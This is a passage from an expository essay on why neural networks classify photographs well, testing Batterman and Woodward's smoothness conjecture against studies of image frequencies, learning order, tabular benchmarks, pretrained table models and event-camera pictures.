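Feinman and Lake replaced the ordinary penalty on squared weights, which does not favour smooth filters, with one that does. They trained a network 20 times on silhouettes of 20 kinds of object and calculated the covariance Σ between the weights of the resulting filters. They then trained new networks with the penalty θᵀΣ⁻¹θ instead of θᵀθ, where θ is the list of a filter's weights. For two neighbouring weights with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the new penalty is 1.1 for (1, 1) and 10 for (1, −1), while the ordinary penalty is 2 for both.

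With only three training images for each of ten new kinds of silhouette, accuracy rose from 53.0 to 82.1 per cent. On ten classes of small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, with ten training images per class, a penalty learned from silhouettes raised accuracy from 70.0 to 77.6 per cent. Both tests were small, with 60 and 200 test images, and Feinman and Lake had picked classes with clear shapes. Still, the experiment comes close to a working version of Batterman and Woodward's idea. It keeps the preference for low-norm functions but changes the norm so that it is low for smooth filters. The ordinary ℓ2 penalty, which also prefers low norms, did much worse.

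### Networks that learn the layout

Convolution cannot be essential, because other networks now classify photographs very well. The main example is the transformer, which lets every part of the input exchange information with every other part. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that a transformer working on patches of 16 by 16 pixels did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but as well or better when trained on the much larger JFT-300M dataset. In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues gave a transformer individual pixels instead of patches, with no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, and it still classified images well.

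Fully connected networks can also learn local connections. Neyshabur showed this in 2020 with a training method that pushes small weights to exactly zero. The network reached about 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to that of Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network.

Image smoothness helps make this possible. In a set of scrambled photographs, pixels that used to be neighbours still have strongly correlated brightness, so the correlations alone show roughly which pixels were close together. If pixels were independent, only the labels could reveal the layout. Training on shifted copies of each picture, a common form of data augmentation, also reveals the layout, because a shift moves each pixel's value to its neighbour.

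Building the image layout into the network seems to help most in the first layers and less in deep networks. *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* (2023) reports on a version of Mixer that combined randomly chosen positions instead of organised groups of patches. Shallow networks of this kind did worse than the normal Mixer on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs. When only one of four blocks used random positions, the loss of accuracy came from the first block, which takes in patches of the image itself, where neighbouring patches are correlated. The random version caught up when it had more layers, since it could then combine all the patches anyway.

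## Is the smooth part of an image enough to classify it?

The restated argument holds only if the correct labels depend mostly on the broad, high-variance patterns in photographs. Researchers can test this by removing parts of the images and measuring how well classifiers still perform. Broad patterns identify many objects fairly well. But networks can also classify images from faint detail, and even the broad patterns contain information that no measure of smoothness captures.

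### Filtering the pictures

A low-pass filter removes an image's high spatial frequencies and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass filter removes the low frequencies and leaves faint lines and texture. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks on filtered pictures and tested them on pictures filtered the same way. The table gives the networks' test accuracies in per cent.

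| Dataset | Unfiltered | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |

The low-pass filter for ImageNet kept the lowest 45 by 45 of 224 by 224 frequencies, or 4 per cent of them. These would hold about 90 per cent of the variance if ImageNet's power law applied at all frequencies. Removing the other 96 per cent lowered the network's accuracy by only 5.4 points, which supports the premise that labels depend mostly on the smooth part of an image.

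The high-pass filter was much milder, removing only the average brightness and the waves whose stripes run exactly horizontally or vertically. By the same calculation, these waves hold more than a third of the variance, yet accuracy fell by only 1.2 points without them. So the variance of a set of waves is a poor guide to how much removing them lowers accuracy, at least when the remaining waves show the same objects.

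Yin and colleagues also tried much harsher filters on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Networks classified over 30 per cent of the pictures correctly when the low-pass filter left only blobs of colour. They reached 50 per cent accuracy on high-pass pictures whose remaining detail was nearly invisible to people. Accuracy fell faster as the filters removed more low frequencies than as they removed more high ones, but both bands carry a lot of information about the class.

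Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a sharper contrast by training ResNet-18 on filtered CIFAR-10 images and testing it on the originals. The filters separated low frequencies from high ones at a radius r in the frequency plane.

| Radius r | Trained on waves within r | Trained on waves beyond r |
|---|---|---|
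| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All the networks labelled at least 93 per cent of their own training pictures correctly, but most of those trained on high frequencies did no better than guessing on whole pictures. This result doesn't rule out useful information about the class in the high frequencies, because the test pictures also contained strong low-frequency waves that were absent from these networks' training and could easily swamp what they had learned. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the test pictures too.

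Wang and colleagues also compared a network trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels. After one pass through the data, the network with true labels could correctly classify about 40 per cent of the training pictures using only the waves within radius 4. The network with shuffled labels learned almost nothing from those waves and took about three times as long to fit the training set. Wang and colleagues conjecture that true labels favour low frequencies because they were assigned by people, who see mostly the broad patterns. If they are right, the labels match the high-variance directions partly because of human eyesight, and not only because photographs are smooth.

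### Accurate networks also use fine detail

Yin and colleagues added single waves to CIFAR-10 test pictures to see which ones caused errors. An ordinary network made many errors for all but the lowest frequencies, so its output was far from smooth along the directions in which photographs vary least. Training on noisy copies of the pictures made the network much more resistant to high-frequency waves but reduced its accuracy on clean pictures from 96.3 to 93.7 per cent. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered on purpose to cause errors, increased resistance similarly but reduced clean accuracy to 87.3 per cent. Making the function smoother in the directions of fine detail therefore reduced accuracy on clean pictures, because fine detail helps to identify the class.

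Networks can rely on very few frequencies to recognise some classes. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) ranked frequencies by how much the networks depend on them to recognise each class, then kept only the top few per cent in the test pictures. With the top 10 per cent, most of the networks recognised container ships well, but they also labelled many other pictures as container ships, so a few frequencies were enough to trigger the label even when the picture showed something else. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) extends the search to all of ImageNet by testing random combinations of frequencies and narrowing them down in stages.

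Low and middle frequencies also matter most for networks pre-trained on unfiltered pictures. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023) tested several convolutional networks and two kinds of transformer on filtered ImageNet pictures. As the low-pass filter's cutoff increased, accuracy rose slowly up to frequency 7, quickly through the low and middle frequencies, and slowly again above 56. The more accurate networks were better at using the low and middle frequencies. None of them could classify well from high frequencies alone, but they had not been trained on high-pass pictures, unlike the networks in Yin and colleagues' harsh tests.

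Newer models can use the broad patterns very well. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures given to a large open version of CLIP, without retraining it. The model had to sort distorted pictures, sketches and silhouettes into 16 broad categories. Blurring cut its accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the same as the average for people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

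Blurring the pictures also changed what the model relied on. Some of the test pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When the model chose either the shape or the texture, it followed the shape in 60 per cent of cases on the original pictures and 96 per cent on the blurred ones, the same as people. So the model had learned enough about broad shape to classify by it, but often used texture when it was available. The test was easy because it had only sixteen categories, and telling apart ImageNet's many breeds of dog probably takes more detail.

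### Amplitude and phase

Keeping the broad waves of a picture preserves both the amplitude of each wave, which is its strength, and its phase, which is the position of its peaks. The picture's smoothness, as measured by the power spectrum, depends only on the amplitudes.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) illustrates the difference with photographs of a bird and a snake. Combining the snake's amplitudes with the bird's phases produces what looks like a noisy picture of the bird, and the opposite combination looks like a noisy snake. Psychologists and engineers have known since the early 1980s that people recognise pictures mainly by phase.

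The four-pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½) are each the sum of a constant, a wave with one cycle across the row and a wave with two cycles, with the same amplitudes in both rows. In the first row, the waves all peak at the first pixel and cancel everywhere else, which makes a single bright spot. Moving the one-cycle wave along by one pixel produces the second row, which has a plateau instead of a spot. If we treat the last pixel as a neighbour of the first, the average product of pixels one or two apart is zero in both rows, so these averages cannot distinguish them.

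The same holds for collections of pictures whose statistics are the same at every position. The amplitudes fix all pairwise correlations, and the phases affect only correlations among three or more pixels. An edge forms where many waves line up, so edges and outlines depend on the phases. Ruderman's measures of smoothness are all pairwise, so they don't depend on the phases.

The filtering experiments cannot show whether smoothness itself identifies the class. A blurred photograph keeps the phases of its remaining waves, and a network may classify it by the shapes those phases create. A test of smoothness alone would have to keep the pairwise correlations between pixels and destroy everything else.

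### Which statistics networks learn first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made imitations of CIFAR-10 called clones. In one clone, each class was a Gaussian distribution with the same average image and covariances as the real class, so the images look like coloured fog. Another clone was made with a separate generative network trained on each class, and it also reproduces some of the higher-order structure. The most realistic clone was CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial photographs that Karkada and colleagues also used.

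They trained copies of ResNet-18 from the same starting weights, one on the real pictures and one on each clone, and tested them all on real pictures. The network trained on the Gaussian clone was as accurate as the one trained on real pictures for about the first 50 steps. The generative networks' clone kept up for about 1,000 steps, and CIFAR-5m for about 2,000. Fifty steps cover 6,400 pictures, about an eighth of one pass through the training set, and the full training run lasted 200 passes. So averages and pairwise correlations explain what the network learns at the beginning, but it soon learns things that no Gaussian clone contains.

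The same order appeared in several other networks, including a transformer and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. A small fully connected network, however, eventually did better on real images after training on the Gaussian clone than after training on the generative networks' clone. Exact covariances seem to have helped it more than approximate higher-order correlations.

The earlier paper *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) is related but concerns the functions networks learn instead of the data. It reports that networks first learn what is essentially a linear classifier, then more complex functions.

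Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the test by training networks on real pictures and testing them on altered ones. For example, they changed pictures of aeroplanes as little as possible while giving the whole set the average and covariances of the truck class. A network that relies on pairwise statistics should classify these aeroplanes as trucks. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, assigned the new class to over 40 per cent of such pictures after about 1,000 steps, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. This tendency faded later in training, and by the end of the 65,536 steps the rate was often below that of guessing. Larger and smaller versions of the networks behaved similarly.

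Belrose and colleagues also generated pictures from the averages and covariances alone. The artificial CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like their classes, but the artificial MNIST digits are easy to read. Networks trained on MNIST also kept most of their ability to classify such pictures throughout training. Because the digits are centred, the average brightness at each position already shows most of the digit's shape. Pairwise statistics are therefore much more useful for classifying centred digits than photographs.

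### Why a steep spectrum helps a network to learn phases

If networks need the phases, learning should be slow, because phases are hard to learn on their own. Ricci and colleagues worked out how hard with a model that has two classes of artificial pictures with N pixels. One class is Gaussian noise with statistics that are the same everywhere. The other is the same noise with one wave altered. If the wave's phase is φ, they replace it with

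φ + ε sin φ + U,

where ε is a fixed number and U is a random turn of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The term with sin φ makes some phases more common than others. The random turn hides this from every pairwise correlation, because those correlations average to the same values as in the noise. It does not hide it from correlations among four pixels, because four equal turns of this kind always add up to a whole number of full circles. The two classes therefore have identical averages and identical power spectra, and the simplest statistics that separate them involve four pixels at a time.

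The learner is a single artificial neuron with N weights whose squares sum to 1. It sees each example once. To separate the classes, it has to turn its weights towards the altered wave. Its overlap with that wave, a, is 1 if the weights match the wave and about 1/√N for random starting weights. When all waves have the same variance, as in whitened pictures, the part of the loss that drives the weights towards the wave is proportional to a⁴. Its slope is proportional to a³, which is tiny at the start.

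By a rough calculation, the neuron needs about N³ examples. With step size δ, the overlap a takes about 1/(δa²) steps to grow noticeably, which is N/δ at the starting value of a. Each example also pushes the weights in a random direction by about δ, and these pushes add up to more than the starting overlap unless δ is below about 1/N². At that step size, the overlap needs about N³ steps to grow, and each step uses a new example. Ricci and colleagues proved that the neuron learns nothing about the altered wave with far fewer than N³ examples, and that it finds the wave with somewhat more than N³ log² N. In simulations with 100 pixels, the neuron found nothing after 100 or 10,000 examples but found the wave after a million.

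Now suppose that the altered wave has variance λ and most of the others have variance 1. The term in the loss becomes proportional to λ²a⁴. In a steep spectrum, a few waves have variances that grow with the number of pixels. If λ is about √N, λ² is about N, and the term starts at about the same size as it would if the classes differed in their pairwise correlations. The table compares the cases, ignoring constants and using N = 1,024 for the last column.

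| How the classes differ | Size of the loss term at the start | Examples needed to find the wave | With 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise correlations, equal variances | 1/N | N log N | about 7,000 |
| Phase of one wave, equal variances | 1/N² | N³ | about 1 billion |
| Phase of one wave with variance √N | 1/N | N log N | about 7,000 |

In the last row, both classes have the same spectrum, so the spectrum cannot distinguish them. It helps only by making the amplitude of the useful wave large enough for the neuron to respond to. As with a fully connected network, scrambling the pixels would not remove the advantage.

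The N³ result is a theorem, but the near-linear one is a conjecture. Ricci and colleagues calculated how the overlaps change on average and left out one source of randomness that nobody has yet computed for data of this kind. They also simplified the spectrum to a few very strong waves and a flat remainder.

Their simulation shows that the neuron needs much more training after it first turns towards the altered wave. The simulation used 300 pixels and six strong waves, and the altered wave was not the strongest. After about 100,000 examples, the neuron had turned towards all six. It then gradually dropped the five that were useless for classification and settled on the altered one. The loss did not begin to fall until about a million examples. That is still well under N³, which is 27 million here, but the reduction is smaller than the table suggests.

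The λ² in the loss also means that a steep spectrum makes the informative phase harder to learn if it belongs to a faint wave, one whose variance is below average. Similarly, a classifier needs more norm to use faint components. The mechanism therefore favours the phases of broad waves, which determine where the large shapes in a picture are, over those of the finest waves.

### Tests on textures and photographs

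Ricci and colleagues checked the order of learning on greyscale photographs of cotton and lace. They trained a small fully connected network on 16 by 16 pixel patches, then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they swapped between the two classes. At first the network did about equally well on both, so it was relying on the amplitudes. Later it got worse on the swapped patches but kept improving on the ordinary ones, because it had begun to use the phases.

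They then trained networks on three versions of the textures:

- the original patches
- patches with every amplitude set to 1, which flattens the spectrum
- patches in which the lace had the amplitudes of the cotton

In the last two versions, the network can use only the phases to tell cotton from lace. With flat amplitudes, it started learning much later than on the original patches. With the cotton's amplitudes, it started much sooner than with flat ones, even though the amplitudes didn't help tell the classes apart. The result held for patches of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels.

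The experiments on photographs used ResNet-18, trained on ten broad ImageNet categories such as dogs, insects, fruit and boats. As before, flattening the amplitudes delayed learning, and giving every picture the same average amplitudes sped it up. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with two optimisers.

The results of these tests go in the direction the theory predicts, but the tests measure when the loss starts to fall, not how many examples a network needs as images get larger. The ResNet results are open to the same doubt as the whitening results for convolutional networks, because flattening the amplitudes also removes local correlations. The results for the fully connected network on textures are cleaner evidence.

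If the explanation is right, the smoothness of photographs helps a network learn to classify them but doesn't itself identify the class. This differs from Batterman and Woodward's proposal that smooth functions match smooth images. In Ricci and colleagues' model, the two classes are equally smooth, and the right classifier resembles a smooth picture no more than a wrong one does. Smoothness helps because it concentrates the variance in a few waves, so a network trained by gradient descent learns from those waves first and finds the informative phases among them. This justifies favouring high-variance directions when searching for a classifier, but it doesn't establish which of the functions that fit the training data will generalise best.

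### Correlations among more than two pixels

Batterman and Woodward hold that smoothness cannot determine an image's class, because their main thesis is that pairwise correlations can separate objects but not identify them. They compare this to a block made of layers of a conductor and an insulator. How well the block conducts heat depends on how the layers are arranged as well as on the proportions of the two materials.

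Their own evidence comes from MNIST. They turned the digits into pure black and white and calculated the probability that two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white, averaged over all positions. They then did the same for three pixels, with the third at a fixed offset from the first. The digits are easier to tell apart in the three-pixel plots than in the two-pixel plots.

This is weak evidence for the general claim. Averaging over positions discards the location of each stroke, and Belrose and colleagues' readable digits show that averages and covariances at fixed positions are nearly enough for MNIST. The claim has much better support for photographs. After the first 50 steps, Refinetti and colleagues' ResNet-18 learned more from real pictures than from Gaussian clones, and Belrose and colleagues' artificial CIFAR-10 pictures are unrecognisable. Textures are a partial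 exception, since the network that sorted cotton from lace made good progress using amplitudes alone.

This view can be compatible with the conjecture about smoothness. If pairwise correlations are not enough to tell a dog from a cat, the smoothness of the picture, which is a pairwise property, cannot be what makes a function assign the right label. A low-norm function could still do so, even when the differences between the classes are of higher order. Refinetti and colleagues train a single neuron to separate two groups of points in neighbouring rectangles. During training, its dividing line first depends only on the averages of the groups, then on their covariances as well, and finally on fourth-order correlations. The line gets more accurate at each stage but remains straight. Higher-order statistics can therefore determine which function is right even when that function is simple.

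The two views can both be true, but Batterman and Woodward do not explain how they are connected. They separate finding objects from naming them, which suggests that smoothness may help a network group pixels into objects, and higher-order correlations may then identify those objects. The experiments on clones and phases do not test whether networks work in these two stages. Ricci and colleagues' mechanism is better supported at present, because they have calculated how it works and shown its effect on real pictures. It relies on the variances of the waves, and it would work just as well for data with a steep spectrum and no smooth objects.

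## Do networks do worse on data that are not smooth?

If networks classify photographs well because low-norm functions suit smooth images, they should do worse on data that are not smooth. Batterman and Woodward make this prediction and cite research on tabular data to support it. Each row of a table describes a case, such as a patient, and each column records one fact about it, such as age. The columns can be in any order, so adjacent values in a row have no reason to be similar.

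A network's accuracy at predicting loan defaults is not comparable to its accuracy at classifying dog breeds, so research on tables compares networks with another method, decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one column (such as whether age is above 40), and gives the same answer for every row that takes the same path. Random forests average many trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones.

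### Trees against networks in 2022

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four networks on 45 tables. Two of the networks were transformers and two were fully connected, one plain and one with residual connections (called ResNet, though it has no convolutions). Training sets had at most 10,000 rows, and each method got about 400 rounds of tuning per table.

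The trees outperformed the networks at every tuning budget. Some researchers had attributed the gap to columns of categories, such as job titles, which networks handle awkwardly. The gap narrowed when Grinsztajn and colleagues kept only numerical columns, but most of it remained.

One of their selection rules probably helped the trees. They dropped a table as too easy if a linear model came within 5 per cent of both a ResNet and boosted trees. A very smooth function does nearly as well as anything else on such tables, so a preference for smooth functions would not have hurt the networks there.

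### Smoothing, useless columns and rotation

To find out why tree-based models outperformed neural networks, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the tabular datasets and measured how the gap in performance changed. They used only numerical columns and classification tasks.

Grinsztajn and colleagues first smoothed the training labels, replacing each row's label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby rows, and left the test rows alone. Mild smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the trees but barely affected the networks. So the trees had learned abrupt patterns that also held on the test rows, and the networks had mostly missed them. This is direct evidence about function smoothness, since "nearby" rows are those with similar feature values. Grinsztajn and colleagues connect the result with Rahaman and colleagues' finding that networks learn slowly varying functions first.

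Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested the effect of uninformative columns. Boosted trees lost little accuracy without the less important half of the columns and did badly when trained on that half alone, which means many columns in these tables carry almost no information. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the other models, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

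Ghorbani and colleagues' formula for kernel methods suggests why useless columns hurt networks. When all columns vary equally, the effective dimension is the number of columns, and learning a degree-2 function takes roughly the square of that number of examples. Ten useful columns would require about 100 examples, and adding thirty useless ones would raise that to about 1,600. The formula strictly holds only for large numbers of columns, but it clearly implies that useless columns increase the number of examples required. A decision tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it.

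The last change rotated the tables, replacing each column with a random mixture of all the columns. The ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, as expected for a network whose first layer connects every unit to every input. The other models got worse, and networks moved ahead of trees.

Rotating the data can make a simple rule harder for a decision tree to learn. Suppose the label depends only on whether x is above zero, so a tree needs one cut. If we rotate the data by replacing x and a second column y with u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, the rule becomes "u + v is above zero". Its boundary is a diagonal line, and a tree can only cut parallel to the axes. If the points are spread evenly over a square in u and v, a tree that divides u into 25 strips and then cuts each strip once on v needs 49 cuts and still mislabels 1 per cent of the points. Each unit in a fully connected network computes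 a weighted sum of its inputs, so it finds the diagonal line as easily as the original one.

Irrelevant columns also hurt fully connected networks because these networks are unaffected by rotation. Before such a learner can discard "age", it has to learn that age is a meaningful direction and not an arbitrary mixture of columns. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of examples any such learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

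### What these experiments leave untested

None of the three experiments varies how much neighbouring inputs resemble one another. Grinsztajn and colleagues kept only tables whose columns record different kinds of facts, which excluded images and other signals. None of the models they compared is built to treat neighbouring columns differently from distant ones. Reordering the columns to vary smoothly would not have helped the trees or the fully connected networks, because column order does not affect how either learns.

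The lack of local correlation in tables therefore cannot explain why a fully connected network does worse than a tree. A flat covariance spectrum could help explain it, and tables may well have one. Grinsztajn and colleagues transformed every column to have the same bell-shaped distribution before training the networks, so no single column stood out by its variance, and any steepness in the spectrum had to come from correlations between columns. They did not measure the spectrum. Karkada and colleagues could not predict a kernel method's learning curve on the mushroom table, but that is a separate problem, because their formula needs roughly Gaussian data.

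The results support half of Batterman and Woodward's account. A preference for smooth functions can hurt when the right function changes abruptly, so it helps only when it suits the task. Results on tabular data don't support the other half, which is about pixels resembling their neighbours.

### Networks have caught up

The comparison with trees has changed a great deal since 2022. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 tables from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They kept only 12 of the 47 tables they traced to the 2022 benchmark. They tuned every method with up to 200 settings, then also tried averaging the predictions from each method's best settings.

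With tuning alone, CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first. When averaging was added, networks were on average the strongest single models, and the top three were TabM (a network), LightGBM (boosted trees) and RealMLP (a fully connected network). Erickson and colleagues call the contest between trees and networks a false dichotomy, because combining the two works better than using either alone.

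A different kind of network has since outperformed boosted trees on small tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer trained once on about 100 million artificial tables. Given a real table with labelled and unlabelled rows, it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, with scores scaled so that the best method gets 1 and the worst 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost. After tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822.

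The artificial tables used in training determine which functions TabPFN tends to fit. Hollmann and colleagues generated each table from a random network of causes and effects, in which some links were smooth functions and others were sharp categories or small decision trees. Training on such tables approximates Bayesian prediction. The generator acts as the prior, which is the probability assigned to each function before seeing any data. They also tested several methods on simple functions of one input. An ordinary fully connected network fitted a step function badly, and CatBoost could fit only piecewise constant functions. TabPFN fitted both smooth functions and the step, although it is also a neural network.

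Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Mitra*, measured how much the prior matters by training the same kind of network on data from different generators. The table gives the networks' average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). "Extra trees" are collections of partly random decision trees.

| Artificial training tables | Test on causal-model tables | Test on extra-tree tables | Test on real tables |
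|---|---|---|---|
| Causal models | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.857 |
| Extra trees | 0.805 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.843 |
| Single decision trees | 0.796 | 0.866 | 0.839 |

A network trained only on tables made by causal models did much worse on tree-made tables than a network trained on tree-made tables. On real tables, the choice of training data mattered much less. The four scores were within 0.018 of one another, while a single network's scores varied far more than that from table to table. The final model, Mitra, was trained on a mix of tables made by causal models and several kinds of tree, and it beat networks with narrower priors.

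Others arrived at the same method. *TabICL* (2025) drew 30 per cent of its artificial tables from tree-based generators because tree-based models do well on real tables. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (den Breejen, Bae and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on tables that look nothing like real data but have very intricate boundaries between classes. After further training on real tables, the network could form intricate boundaries that ordinary networks do not.

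### Does the prediction survive?

By 2026 the evidence covered many more kinds of table. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares eleven methods on 142 tables, including some where the test rows come from a later date than the training rows or from groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from the training data. Pretrained networks clearly beat all the other methods on half of the tables, and at least one of them matched the best rival on another fifth. They did worse than rivals on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tables where the test rows came from new groups. Once the analysis accounted for those two properties, a large number of columns or a time-ordered split made no significant difference.

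Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a pretrained network, now ranks first on TabArena and overall on the *Beyond IID* tables. Tuned and averaged fully connected networks, rather than tree models, still lead on new groups, later dates and very large tables.

Results vary more within single fields. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that an earlier version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 tables for predicting whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose. On the 94 biomedical tables of *TabBioMed* (2026), a pretrained network was among the best five methods on 88, but trees and simpler methods often were too. By contrast, another study is titled *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

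So the prediction fails as Batterman and Woodward stated it. Tables have no smoothness between neighbouring columns, yet networks trained by gradient descent are now the best single method on most of them. But the prediction was about networks "as currently configured", and the networks that overtook trees were configured differently, largely in their inductive bias.

Engineers can remove a preference for smooth functions without changing the data, as one part of Prior Labs' TabPFN-3.5 design shows. Suppose a column holds 1,000 equally common category codes, numbered 0 to 999. After standardisation, neighbouring codes differ by only about 0.0035, so a function that gives them outputs 1 apart needs a slope of about 289. The model also receives each value passed through sine and cosine waves of many learned frequencies. If one wave alternates between +1 and −1 from each code to the next, a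 coefficient of 0.5 on that wave is enough to make the outputs 1 apart. A function that changes abruptly with the original number is therefore smooth in the new representation and needs only a small norm.

The model also receives each value's rank within its column. Replacing incomes with their logarithms doesn't change their ranks or the splits a decision tree can make. Both additions give a network abilities that trees already had.

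This is good evidence for Batterman and Woodward's broader thesis that a learner's preferences must fit its data, but not for the conjecture about smoothness. Pretrained networks fit tables because the artificial tables they were trained on resemble real ones in how labels depend on columns, and that resemblance does not involve smoothness of the inputs.

### Pictures from an event camera

Pictures from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness, are a case closer to photographs. Their power spectrum is flatter than that of the original ImageNet photographs (an exponent of 1.48 against 2.46). By the same calculation as before, the ten directions of greatest variance in a 32 by 32 greyscale picture account for about 19 per cent of the total variance, against 59 per cent for ImageNet.

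Kihara and colleagues used a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, trained on event recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. It classified 48.4 per cent of new event pictures correctly, while a ResNet-34 trained on the ordinary photographs classified 73.9 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

The 25-point gap for event pictures is consistent with the conjecture, but it probably comes more from missing information than from the flatter spectrum. Event pictures have no colour, and they omit the brightness of flat surfaces. Losing colour alone considerably hurts networks that have learned to use it. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 73.9 to 62.4 per cent when Kihara and colleagues turned its test photographs grey. Pirovano's test on CIFAR-10 was cleaner because it changed only the amplitudes, and even a completely flat spectrum lowered accuracy by only about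 ten points.

Kihara and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what other networks could learn from the event-trained network. They trained new networks on ordinary photographs to imitate the event network's outputs on the matching event pictures. A network trained on these outputs alone reached 53.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. One trained mostly on the true labels, with the outputs as a supplement, reached 69.7 per cent, still below the 73.9 per cent of the network trained without the outputs.

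In exchange, the imitators relied less on colour and fine texture. The mixed imitator scored 64.6 per cent on greyscale images, two percentage points above the ordinary network. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the imitators classified it by shape much more often, as people do. They were more robust to high-frequency noise, but their accuracy fell more when Kihara and colleagues cut images into tiles and shuffled them. The preference for shape also helped on other tasks where outlines matter alongside other cues.

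All the networks in this comparison were trained on the same kind of photographs, with the same spectrum. Only their training targets differed, which led them to learn different functions. The network trained only on the event verdicts had smoother first-layer filters than the ordinary network, although its teacher had learned from rougher pictures. The smoothness of a network's filters therefore does not simply match the smoothness of the pictures used to train it or its teacher.

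### Data or function class?

A referee raised a more general objection to Batterman and Woodward, suggesting that any feature of the data that helps learning can be redescribed as a restriction on the functions the network effectively chooses from. If a network prefers low-norm functions and these suit photographs, its success could be attributed to this restriction rather than to the photographs.

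For some features of the inputs, the referee is exactly right. Suppose a linear classifier with coefficients w sees transformed images Mx, where M is an invertible matrix such as the one that whitens a dataset. Then

w · (Mx) = (Mᵀw) · x = a · x, where a = Mᵀw.

Preferring a small ‖w‖ on the transformed images is the same as preferring a small ‖(Mᵀ)⁻¹a‖ on the originals. In the simplest case, measuring one pixel in finer units can change which function has the lowest norm. Changing the images and changing the norm are therefore two ways to describe the same learner, and the covariance spectrum of photographs can always be treated as a property of either the images or the norm.

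Batterman and Woodward accept that such redescription is "sometimes possible" and make two replies. One is that the data affect generalisation however one describes the matter. They give the example of networks that fit random labels and then fail on new images.

This reply succeeds because the labels enter Canatar and colleagues' formula separately, through the coefficients v, while the λ's depend on the inputs and the kernel together and so can be redescribed. No restriction on the functions, fixed in advance, can make both the true labels and random ones easy to learn. However, shuffling the labels leaves the photographs just as smooth, so the example is as much evidence against the smoothness conjecture as it is for the importance of data.

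Their other reply is that some helpful features of the data are not restrictions on functions. For instance, few photographs are halfway between a cat and a dog, so few examples lie near the boundary between classes. In a simple example, inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, the label is "yes" above 0.5, and the learner places its threshold midway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it has seen. With ten examples spread evenly, it mislabels about 5 per cent of new inputs on average. If inputs never fall between 0.2 and 0.8, it makes no errors once it has seen one example of each label. The learner, the available thresholds and the correct rule are the same in both cases.

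The referee could count all thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 as one function, because they give identical labels on the second set of inputs. The class of functions would then be smaller, but its definition would depend on where the inputs fall. The referee would therefore have conceded that the data matter, and the remaining disagreement would be only about terminology.

### Is there one right ordering of hypotheses?

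Batterman and Woodward argue more generally that no fixed order for trying hypotheses matches how well the hypotheses generalise in every domain. Philosophers and statisticians have often assumed that one order suits any data, such as linear before quadratic, fewer parameters before more, or, for Karl Popper, the easiest to falsify first. In Batterman and Woodward's view, a preference for simplicity works only when it encodes facts about the domain. Their example of a domain where the preference for low norms fails is tabular data.

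*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* seems to suggest the opposite. Mingard, Rees and colleagues attribute networks' success to a very general preference for simple functions, combined with structured data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function's outputs. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they estimate it from how much a compression method shrinks the list of outputs.

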